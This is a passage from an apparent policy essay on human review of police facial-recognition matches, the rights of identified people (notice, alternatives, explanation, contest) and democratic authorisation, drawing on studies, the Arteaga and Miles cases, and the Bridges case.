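The experiment was also easier than police work because the system was wrong on one pair in 13, while at the Metropolitan Police's recent rate an officer would meet one false alert in about 200. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* reports that a system can help people with rare errors but can also hide those errors by biasing them. Its review of earlier work found that people and software working together rarely do as well as they should.

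### Checks in the street and at the station

Fussey and Murray (2019) watched police officers check matches during live operations. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* covers six of the force's early deployments, in which the system produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the match was right for eight and wrong for 14.

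Officers therefore caught at most 16 of the 30 false matches for which the outcome is known, and fewer if some of the people they let go were on the watchlist. They wrongly accepted the other 14, almost half. Volunteers in Maryland accepted a quarter of the different-person pairs when the label read "same". The comparison is rough because officers have to decide quickly, while the person is walking away. They may also reasonably stop someone they are unsure about, since a question or a document can settle the matter. That is how the 14 people were cleared, but only after the police had stopped them.

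The software has improved a great deal since then, but London has had too few recent false alerts to show whether officers have improved too. In 2024–25, officers left four of ten wrongly flagged people alone, a slightly lower proportion than in the trials.

A reviewer at a police station usually has nobody to question and must rely on the pictures alone. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after officers had compared the images themselves. This human check did not corroborate the software's match, because the officers relied on the same faces and the same resemblance could mislead both.

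Checking other evidence may be far more useful than looking at the face again. American police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. A reviewer who studied only her face could have missed that difference, which plainly ruled her out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes her case and counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. That count cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many other bad matches reviewers stopped.

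A survey cannot measure how well people check matches. The Home Office questioned 779 police database users in 2026, a much larger group than anyone has observed at work, but users can only describe how they believe they check matches. Someone who never learns that a match was wrong cannot report having missed it. White and colleagues suggest a better method, to slip cases with known answers into the ordinary workload and count the mistakes.

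### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require a substantive human role. A Washington State law, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

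Green found that policies that require human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. He reads most of the research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do any of the tasks these policies require. He concludes that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff. He would require agencies to prove that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

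His claim covers all government algorithms, including those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk, and these predictions are harder to check than an identity. The experiments on faces still support his claim for one common arrangement, where a person without special skill sees the software's answer before deciding whether to agree. Daily practice with the software did not help the passport officers, and participants in the time-pressure experiment gave up correct answers when the system contradicted them.

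"Cannot reliably" is harder to assess without a standard for how reliable a reviewer needs to be. The Maryland volunteers rejected 75% of different-person pairs labelled "same". A police force could not responsibly use them as its only safeguard, but the check would still help three out of four wrongly matched people. Green's evidence is strongest against assuming that any human check is enough, but it does not show that better reviewers or a better procedure would also fail.

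### What trained examiners can do

Forensic facial examiners compare faces feature by feature, often for court cases, after training that can last several years. The main study of their ability, *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), compared them with several other groups, including fingerprint examiners, students and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The researchers chose difficult pairs of faces, and the facial examiners worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools. Facial examiners and super-recognisers both did better than fingerprint examiners and students, though individuals varied widely.

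A reanalysis by Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, gives the examiners' answers for each pair. There were 57 examiners and 20 pairs, eight of which showed two different people. Each examiner answered on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "not the same person" to strong support for "same person". How well they did as reviewers depends on how strong an answer must be to count as confirming a match. The percentages below are calculated from their answers.

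| Answer needed to confirm a match | Different-person pairs wrongly confirmed | Same-person pairs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Any lean towards "same person" | 13.6% | 78.5% |
| At least "support" | 6.1% | 51.9% |
| "Strong support" | 0.9% | 23.1% |

Examiners can therefore make very few wrongful confirmations if a police force accepts losing most of the correct ones. The passport officers could not make this trade-off because their test allowed only a yes or no for each face.

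These figures also replace the earlier invented example of a reviewer who rejected 80% of false alerts and only 2% of correct ones. If any lean towards "same" counts as a confirmation, the examiners rejected 86% of the false pairs but also 21% of the true ones. At those rates, reviewing the Metropolitan Police's alerts for 2024–25 would prevent about nine mistaken stops and discard about 440 correct alerts. That would be justified only if a mistaken stop were about fifty times as bad as a missed alert. The test overstates how many correct alerts would be lost, because it used unusually hard pairs and an officer in the street can use more than photographs.

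Candidate lists are difficult even for the people who are best at matching faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler and colleagues compared seven super-recognisers with examiners and students. On a test with pairs of pictures, the super-recognisers scored 97%, the examiners 90% and the students 82%. On a test with candidate lists, the scores fell to 76%, 69% and 46%.

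In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more. The two kinds of expert are not interchangeable, because a graded answer lets an investigator tell a weak resemblance from a strong one.

Even so, the examiners may overstate the strength of their evidence. Aggadi and colleagues estimated a likelihood ratio for the examiners' answers, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. For the pair that the examiners most firmly supported as a match, the ratio was about 27. Most of them had chosen "strong support" for that pair, a phrase that one scale for forensic practitioners uses for ratios of 1,000 to 10,000.

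If a candidate had a one in 1,000 chance of being the offender before the comparison, a ratio of 1,000 would raise that chance to about 50%, but a ratio of 27 would raise it to less than 3%. An investigator who hears "strong support" could easily mistake the second case for the first. The estimate of 27 comes from the examiners as a group and from hard pairs, so one examiner's opinion about a clear photograph could be worth more or less. Still, it suggests that police should look for other evidence even after an expert confirms a match.

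Few police forces could send every match to a forensic laboratory, but forces could test their existing staff and have the best performers check the matches. White and colleagues recommend this because the ability to match faces varies widely between people and stays fairly stable over time. *Selecting police super-recognisers* confirmed that officers chosen in this way were unusually good at comparing faces, including when software had picked the lookalikes.

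Training courses look less promising. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the benefits as small and inconsistent. They also cite a 2023 US government audit, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

Examiners' advantage over other people is greatest when they have more time and good pictures, according to research that White and colleagues cite. A police force that gave an expert 15 seconds with a blurred image would lose much of that advantage.

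### Hiding scores, names and records

A police force can also change what the reviewer sees. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two invented cases. Each case had a surveillance camera image of an offender and three lookalike candidates whom the researchers presumed innocent. In the first case, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the second, they randomly assigned each candidate a different background: one had committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard.

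Participants thought whoever had the score of 98 looked most like the offender. Yet the scores did not affect whom they picked, since they chose each of the three candidates about equally often. A criminal record made more difference. Of the participants who picked someone in the second case, 51% chose the candidate with similar past crimes, 26% the one who had been in prison and 23% the former coastguard.

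A quarter of those who made a choice therefore accused a man with a perfect alibi. They may not have noticed it. Only 21 participants passed the researchers' attention check, and the researchers kept those who failed in the analysis. All the candidates in the first case were white and all those in the second were Black, so the difference between the two results might come from the faces rather than the kind of information. This evidence supports hiding criminal records more strongly than hiding scores.

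Both kinds of influence affect experts too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before passing them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was the right one. In another study, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

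Stewart and Kukucka think the safest design leaves out candidates' personal histories, hides the scores and puts the faces in random order. They also describe a less strict version, in which the reviewer records an answer, then sees the score and may change the answer as long as the system logs the change. The time-pressure experiment followed almost the same sequence, and participants abandoned correct answers when the system disagreed. A force that adopts the less strict version should therefore keep a record of the first answer and treat a later switch to "same" with suspicion.

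A score hidden from the reviewer is still useful, because the software has already used it to select the candidate and someone else can combine it with the reviewer's answer afterwards. In its account of the Phillips study, the US standards institute NIST reports that trained people did best when paired with a computer rather than another person. The gain came from combining results that the person and the computer had reached separately. It would probably be smaller in a police search, where the software's result has already determined which candidate the reviewer sees. A different program could provide a more independent result, though both programs and the reviewer may mistake a close lookalike for the right person.

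### Two reviewers

The AI Act's two-person rule rests on the idea that a second reviewer will catch what the first one misses. How often this happens depends on whether the second reviewer judges the match independently. Suppose that software produces 200 false matches and that each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 30% of them. The first reviewer would confirm 60. A second reviewer who judged those 60 independently would confirm 30% of them, or 18, while one who copied the first would confirm all 60.

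Most real reviewers will fall between these extremes. If the second copies the first in a share *q* of cases and judges independently in the rest, the number of false matches that both confirm is

60 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3) = 18 + 42*q*

If each reviewer also rejects 15% of true matches, requiring both to confirm loses about 28% of them, because the second reviewer confirms only 85% of the 85% that the first confirmed.

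| Procedure | False matches confirmed, out of 200 | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 15% |
| Two, and the second always copies | 60 | 15% |
| Two, and the second copies half the time | 39 | 21% |
| Two, working independently | 18 | 28% |

A second reviewer who copies the first reviewer's decisions adds the cost of a salary without changing the results. If the second reviewer decides independently, the check protects 42 more innocent people but nearly doubles the share of true matches lost.

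In the Maryland experiment, seeing a colleague's answer would have raised wrongful confirmations from 19% to 25%, a much smaller increase than if reviewers had simply copied the answer. The greater danger is probably a second reviewer with a long queue who trusts the first and barely checks the match, which the experiment did not test.

Reviewers who never communicate may still make the same mistakes, since some pairs of strangers look alike to almost everyone. On one of the different-person pairs, only two of the 57 examiners leaned towards "same person", but on two others 14 did. If any such lean counts as a confirmation, a single examiner would wrongly confirm about 27 of 200 different-person pairs. Two examiners chosen at random would both confirm about five, compared with fewer than four if their errors were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would still prevent most of the wrong confirmations,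 but it would raise the share of true matches lost from 21% to 36%.

Adding more people can also help if someone averages their answers instead of requiring everyone to agree. In an earlier test, according to NIST, the average of all the examiners' scores reached 0.997, which is almost perfect. Police will not assemble dozens of experts for a minor case such as a stolen parcel, but two or three graded answers contain more information than two yes-or-no answers. Letting reviewers discuss the case first seems to achieve less. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs outperformed individuals but did no better than their stronger member, or fell short of what two independent judgements should achieve.

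Sending the second reviewer only the matches that the first has confirmed saves time, but it makes the second review less independent, because the reviewer will soon realise that every case has already passed. The force could prevent this by mixing in matches that the first reviewer rejected and pairs that it knows show different people. The second reviewer would then have more faces to compare, but the force would also learn how often both reviewers are wrong.

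## What the identified person is owed

Better reviewers and procedures protect people from wrong matches without giving them any part in the process. A reviewer needs agency, meaning the power to reject a match. The identified person has a separate interest in autonomy, which here means being able to run their own life and to respond when a public body makes a claim about who they are. They may have no way to respond even when the reviewer is completely free to reject the match.

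In November 2019, a robber pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. A state analyst searched for the robber's face and found no match, but offered to try again with a better picture. Local detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it, searched the department's records and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then each picked his photograph from a separate set of six, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

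The New York detective could have passed over Arteaga's photograph, and either witness could have picked nobody. Yet Arteaga, who denied the robbery, could not find out which software had selected him, how often it made mistakes or what training the analyst had.

### Four requirements

People can avoid a system or complain about it only if they know it exists, so autonomy requires notice. It also requires a usable alternative, because notice does little for someone who can refuse only by going without a pension or a flight. Once a public body acts on an identification, the person needs an explanation of its basis so they can respond. They also need a way to contest the identification that obliges someone to consider their response, before any harm occurs if possible and otherwise soon enough to limit it.

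These requirements differ in strength. A public body can often justify refusing someone an alternative to automated identification. For example, a man wanted for murder has no claim to be sought only by methods he accepts. Refusing someone the chance to contest a match is much harder to justify, because that chance may be an innocent person's only protection.

Campaigners have often asked for something broader. The non-binding Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which a civil society coalition called The Public Voice launched in 2018, include a "right to human determination", under which a person must make the final decision. The accompanying memorandum states that a human cannot always decide before the machine acts, and calls for a human assessment afterwards if the system fails.

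The White House science office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) came closer to the four requirements. One of its principles covers notice and explanation, and another, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", would let people choose a human instead of an automated system where appropriate, and reach someone who could quickly fix a problem. The Blueprint said that police might have to limit notice to protect sensitive information. It was never binding, and since the change of administration in January 2025 it has been an archived document, not current federal policy.

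In an interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas calls the Blueprint and Article 22 of the GDPR "qualified forms" of a right to a human decision. He understands this primarily as a right to have a human decide in the first place, rather than a right to appeal a machine's decision. The difference is important for a prison sentence. But a right to a human decision would have done little for Arteaga, because humans had made every decision after the search and he needed the means to challenge those decisions.

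### Walking past a signed camera

Suppose a woman on her way to work sees a sign announcing live facial recognition ahead. She keeps walking, and the camera scans her face. She may not have consented, even though she knew about the camera and could have turned round.

To consent, she also has to understand what she is agreeing to and be able to refuse without undue burden. Taking a side street might add two minutes to her walk, but if the camera covers the only entrance to the station, refusing means missing her train. If officers treat turning back as suspicious, refusing could lead to the encounter she wanted to avoid. Many of the people around her will not have read the sign.

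*Policing FRT*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, argues that people do not agree to let police extract and use their biometric data just because they know a camera has filmed them. The argument is especially strong for retrospective searches, because a shopper who notices a CCTV camera in March can hardly have agreed to a search that nobody thought of until June.

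People who go outdoors may accept that a constable could recognise them, but this does not show that they agree to facial recognition. A constable remembers a limited number of faces, while the Metropolitan Police's software compares each passer-by with about 17,000 records. Quickly deleting the templates of people who do not match may help to justify the scan by making the intrusion on each of them slight, but it does not show that anyone agreed to be scanned.

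Signs are still useful because they let residents complain and help someone stopped by officers work out why. In a retrospective search, however, the person may not know that a comparison took place, so they need individual notice. INCLO warns that people who never learn that facial recognition led the police to them may have no effective remedy. Arteaga's lawyer could ask about the search only after learning that it had happened.

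Police could not reasonably notify everyone whose picture appears on a candidate list. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database. If each list held ten people, that would mean 250,000 letters a month, most of which would alarm people whom no officer had considered pursuing. It would be better to notify people when the police acted on the match, for example by stopping them or putting their photograph in a line-up. The police may need to delay notice during an investigation, but usually not after the case closes.

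Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act to inform people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The EU has postponed this part of the Act until December 2027. For law enforcement, Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. It requires the police to make general information available, such as who is processing the data and why, and to give individuals further details in specific cases. National law may allow police to delay, restrict or omit those further details to protect an investigation. Whether a person learns that police have secretly matched them may therefore depend mainly on their own country's law.

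### Airports, China and Aadhaar

An alternative is usable if it serves the same purpose, is not much more burdensome for the person, and is available in practice when they need it.

The Transportation Security Administration offers a fairly good example at US airport checkpoints, where travellers can decline a face scan and have an officer check their identity document instead, without losing their place in the queue. The officer still learns who they are, so the check still works. But a traveller who is late for a flight may not want to argue with staff, and the opt-out is of little use to people who discover it after the camera has photographed them.

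At the border, US citizens may ask Customs and Border Protection for a manual passport inspection instead of a photograph, but since 26 December 2025 a federal rule has let the agency require photographs of all non-citizens when they enter and leave. A manual inspection would establish a foreign visitor's identity just as it does a citizen's, so the government needs a reason other than identification to withhold it, such as wanting a biometric record of who has left the country. Since visitors cannot refuse a required photograph, the government must justify it by that reason rather than by their consent.

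The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued national rules, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June that year. They require organisations that verify identity by face to give people who object another reasonable and convenient way to do it. The technology must also be necessary and intrude as little as possible on personal rights, as China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) reports. The rules do not cover research or the training of algorithms.

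For cameras in public places, the Measures require a public security purpose and a prominent sign, but not the consent of passers-by. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies them in its entry *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* as applying primarily to the private sector. They can help a resident whose housing estate requires a face scan at the gate, but they offer much less to someone the police identify from a street camera. As in the United States, the alternative is available to people taking part in a check, but not to people the state is searching for.

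India's Aadhaar system shows what can happen when the rules provide an alternative that is mostly unavailable in practice. Aadhaar gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph, and many people confirm their identity with a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. The scanner may fail to match the worn fingerprints of an elderly person or a manual labourer, who is willing to be identified but needs another way to do it.

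In September 2018, a majority of India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for state benefits while striking down several other uses. The judges accepted that authentication sometimes fails, but thought the scheme should be repaired rather than abolished. They recorded the government's assurance that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed, and said that regulations should provide another way to prove identity. Justice Chandrachud, who dissented, considered the risk of exclusion a serious constitutional defect.

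Agencies already had official instructions from 2017 to handle exceptions, for example by using an iris scan or a one-time code sent to a phone. If those were not possible, a shop could hand over the food against the Aadhaar card and record the transaction in a register. This arrangement is sensible, but it works only if the shopkeeper knows about it and is willing to use it, and the codes don't help someone without a phone. A failure rate of only 0.2% would turn away 200,000 out of 100 million claimants, and a later judgment in their favour would come too late to feed them that evening. The claimant's autonomy therefore depends on the shopkeeper, who must be free to accept someone the machine has refused.

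### Searching for people who do not want to be found

Police can object that a man with a warrant out for him would take another road if he saw a sign about the cameras, and would decline a scan if he could. If everyone had that choice, the cameras would mostly scan people whom nobody was looking for. This objection is correct as it applies to opt-outs, because autonomy does not include a right to avoid a lawful arrest.

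The objection is weaker against notice. The Metropolitan Police announces its deployments and puts up signs, and it still made 962 arrests in a year. Nobody knows how many wanted people turned back, so the signs may have prevented some arrests, but they clearly did not make the search useless. If police were looking for one kidnapper, a sign might do more harm, but they could then delay notice rather than abandon it.

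The objection also does not apply once officers have stopped someone. A wrongly matched woman could not refuse the comparison, but she should be able to disprove it with a document or a fingerprint, and the police lose nothing by checking. The millions of other people who pass the cameras cannot refuse either, so any permission to scan them has to come from a public decision.

### An explanation she can use

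The fullest European standard for explaining an automated decision comes from a court case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

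The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that CK, whose credit was assessed automatically, has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The credit agency cannot satisfy this right by sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation's main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision.

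Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not have a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This is a practical compromise because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy, and its competitors do not automatically learn how its product works.

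The Court's example needs adapting for facial recognition. A credit applicant might be able to correct or change the data that lowered her score, but an identified person can do little with the information that a different face would have scored lower. He would learn more from seeing both pictures and being told how old the stored one is, how far the score exceeded the threshold, and what else the officers relied on. Someone in Shaun Thompson's position might recognise his brother in the watchlist picture, which he could not learn from a description of the software.

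However, the judgment concerns decisions made solely by automated means under the GDPR. The police are instead covered by the Law Enforcement Directive, whose right of access does not mention the logic of an automated decision. Even outside policing, a public body can argue that adding meaningful human review removes the rights to this explanation and to contest the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem. It covers a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, even if a human also took part. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone arrested by police after a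 face match would have a good argument that Article 86 applied.

EU or national law may restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A police force might also give a very thin answer, such as "the software suggested you and an officer confirmed it", which describes the system's role but leaves an innocent person little to dispute.

The EU did not postpone Article 86, so its original starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk starts in December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

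### Does the second look have to be human?

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. The 2018 law originally required a natural person to carry out the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement in December 2018. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A Brazilian body may therefore use an automated system for the review. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person who contests such a decision can generally demand human intervention.

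Suppose software refuses a benefit claimant because it wrongly finds that her face does not match her photograph. Running the same program on the same two pictures will produce the same refusal. A fingerprint reader could correct the mistake, and might do so more reliably than an official who looks at the two faces again. The Brazilian rule is therefore not necessarily worse for her, provided the review uses new evidence.

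The case for human review is stronger when the system's designers did not foresee the evidence. If the claimant has had facial surgery and brings a letter from her hospital, an official can read it and telephone the surgeon. A right to human intervention makes this possible, but only if the official may act on what they learn. Brazil's right would not apply to a police match, because the law excludes processing for public security or criminal investigation.

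| Rule | What the person can obtain | Guarantees a human reviewer? | Does it cover a police face match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation of a solely automated decision, and a chance to contest it | Generally yes | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Human intervention in a solely automated decision | Yes | Yes, unless a human has already taken a real part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | No | Yes, unless another law restricts it |
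| Brazil, Article 20 | Review of a solely automated decision | No | No |
| New Jersey criminal disclosure | Details of the search relevant to the defence | Not a review right, but a court hears the challenge | Yes, during a prosecution |

### Arteaga's thirteen questions

In New Jersey, the chance to contest a match comes from the right to a fair trial. Arteaga's lawyer asked the prosecution for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the original and edited pictures, the ranked candidates with their scores, details of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. The prosecution supplied two of them, the matched photograph and the first ten candidates.

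The trial judge refused to order the rest. She thought that the New York police were outside the prosecution's control and that their search had produced "nothing more than a photograph". In her view, the two witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest.

The Appellate Division reversed her decision in June 2023. The judges reasoned that if the software had proposed the wrong man, the witnesses would have chosen from photographs that did not include the robber. The missing details could also show whether the police had neglected other suspects. The court made the prosecution, which had asked New York for the search, responsible for obtaining them, and rejected the prosecution's suggestion that Arteaga subpoena them himself.

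But the judges refused to automatically exclude the witnesses' identifications, the prosecution's main evidence, if Arteaga never received the details. They held that the procedure, though flawed, was not unreliable enough to make the identifications inadmissible. If he did receive the details, he could use them to challenge the match at trial.

Prosecutors told the defendant they could not provide the information, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty, and later said he wanted to go home to his children. An innocent man in his position would have had much the same reason to plead guilty, so the plea does not establish whether the match was right. Public defenders told the New Jersey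 Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were still failing to disclose such information and telling lawyers to subpoena it.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) has since narrowed the ruling. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2021, an informant who had not witnessed it recognised a man in footage from two blocks away and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran searches with his profile picture. One ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and another returned pictures of him in all of the top five places. His sister and former girlfriend identified him in other footage from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

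The trial judge had ordered disclosure of the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court rejected this as a mechanical checklist but held that the prosecution must disclose which tools it used and how it used them. This disclosure includes the software's name and version, measures of its performance, information about the database and operator, and the original picture with any edits and the resulting matches. For proprietary material such as source code, a party that wants secrecy must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for the material.

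This order seems sensible. A jury can understand that one search ranked seven other results above Miles more easily than it can understand source code, and Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know how helpful the code would be. The basic facts can also help a defendant work out whether he needs more. Even the state's attorney general accepted that disclosing the picture police searched with and the matches they found was prudent. Poor defendants may find the second stage harder, because Arteaga's successful request relied on a detailed expert statement.

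EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the judgment as requiring disclosure of any use of facial recognition in criminal cases. The court was slightly more cautious, basing its order on the facts before it and describing such basic information as the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases".

Disclosure also has to come early. The New York police named Arteaga in December 2019, but the appeal court did not rule until three and a half years later. He told the New Jersey Monitor that a friend of his aunt could have confirmed he was in Westchester County on the day of the robbery, but had died of COVID-19 before anyone could ask him. Detectives already had the search result when they assembled the photographs for the witnesses, so prosecutors could have given Arteaga's lawyer the basic facts about it as soon as they charged him, while people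 still remembered where he had been.

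## Democratic authorisation of identification systems

If prosecutors had given Francisco Arteaga everything he asked for, he could have challenged the match that led detectives to him. His trial would still not have settled whether the New York police should be able to search their photographs by face, or for which crimes. An officer who reviews a match can also decide only the individual case. She may conclude that the man in front of her is not the man on the watchlist, but she can't shorten the list, raise the threshold for a match or move the cameras to another street, because other people have already made those decisions.

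Democratic authorisation means that an elected body, or others acting under a law it has passed, makes the choices about an identification system after the public has had a chance to examine them. It is separate from human review, and a system can have either without the other. For example, a police force with excellent reviewers could run cameras that nobody outside the force had approved.

### Why the public should decide

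The argument for democratic authorisation has four steps:

1. Decisions about whether to use an identification system, whom to look for and where to look determine who bears the risk of being scanned and wrongly matched.
2. Someone reviewing a single match cannot change those decisions.
3. People whom a public body exposes to such a risk should have a say in whether it does so.
4. An elected body should therefore approve the system and its limits before anyone uses it.

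The Metropolitan Police's threshold illustrates the first two steps. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the force raised it from 0.60 to 0.62 in July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. Between January and early September 2024, the force's cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. At that rate, the 3 million faces scanned in 2024–25 would have produced about 90 false alerts, but there were only ten. The crowds and watchlists may also have changed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, raising the threshold probably spared more people a mistaken stop than officers did by examining alerts, and no officer on the street could have changed it.

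The third step is easier to dispute, because the police already choose which streets to patrol without a vote, even though patrols also expose some people to more stops than others, and because Londoners elect a mayor who oversees the force. Live facial recognition differs from patrols in that it examines everyone who passes, whether or not they have done anything suspicious, and on a scale no patrol could match. The cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*.

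Voting does not give everyone who is scanned a say. Children and tourists cannot vote, and a commuter from Kent cannot vote in London's local elections. This is a reason for a national parliament to set the basic rules, even if a local council then decides whether its own police should use the technology.

### Green's two stages

Green proposes a procedure based on this argument. A public body that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions would first have to publish a written report justifying its use. It could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and approved it.

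The report must first show that the algorithm is suitable. Some uses may cross a "red line" and be unacceptable however well they work. For the rest, Green asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm can handle most of a decision that needs little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should play no part in a decision that needs a lot. In intermediate cases, humans should keep most or all of the decision unless research shows that the algorithm helps.

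By these tests, well-tested software could do much of the work of comparing faces, but a human should decide whether to detain someone. Green would not apply the tests to police facial recognition, because he thinks the police should not use it at all. Greater accuracy would not resolve his objection to surveillance and might make the surveillance worse. But someone who disagrees with him about that can still accept his procedure, which requires the police to justify the system before they buy it.

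The report must also show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green found little evidence that people can do this reliably, so he would presume that they can't until the public body proves otherwise. He suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. If the results are good enough to use the system, the body would keep monitoring it, for instance by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group than another. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required a test of people and software together before use.

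The Metropolitan Police could easily show that false alerts are rare, but would find it harder to show that officers catch them. Because there are so few false alerts, the force would have to test its officers on matches it knew to be wrong. This would take some weeks and a modest budget, which is reasonable for testing a safeguard that the force already relies on in public.

Green's procedure also changes who answers for a mistake. When a law relies on the reviewer to catch errors, a police chief can blame the constable who accepted a bad match. Under Green's procedure, a chief who has signed a report claiming that constables can spot bad matches has to explain why the claim was wrong.

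Green would adapt an existing procedure, notice and comment, for US state and federal agencies. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and explains how the final rule responds to them. A court may later examine whether the agency took the comments seriously. The procedure guarantees the public a chance to comment but not a vote, so an agency could answer every objection and still go ahead.

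### Four ways to give permission

Governments have tried or proposed several arrangements, which differ most in what happens when no elected body has made a decision.

| Model | Who approves the system | What each use requires | If no elected body has approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police policy, tested by courts | The police force | Authorisation by one of the force's own officers | Police may use their general powers |
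| Planned law for England and Wales | Parliament | Grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area | Police carry on under existing powers until the law starts |
| AI Act, live police use | The national parliament, within EU limits | Authorisation by a court or independent authority | Police may not use it |
| US city ordinance | The city council | Compliance with any limits the council sets | City departments may not use it |

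### What Bridges won

Police in England and Wales could start scanning faces without a new statute. The common law gives them a duty to prevent and detect crime, and the courts have held that this duty allows them to make reasonable use of people's photographs. They need specific statutory powers only for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or DNA.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and requires any interference with it to be "in accordance with the law". The rules must be public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Ed Bridges relied on this when he challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

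The appeal judges objected that the force had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The watchlist could include people "where intelligence is required", a category that might cover almost anyone, and none of the force's documents set criteria for choosing a location. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased.

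Yet neither court thought the law required the main safeguards Bridges wanted, which were that police should use the cameras only where they had reason to expect someone they were looking for, only at places such as airports and large events, and only to find serious criminals. The Court of Appeal also considered the effect on a passer-by whom police did not stop to be negligible. It held that the number of people affected did not give this effect more weight, which Holgate and Farbey summarised as a matter of judgement rather than multiplication.

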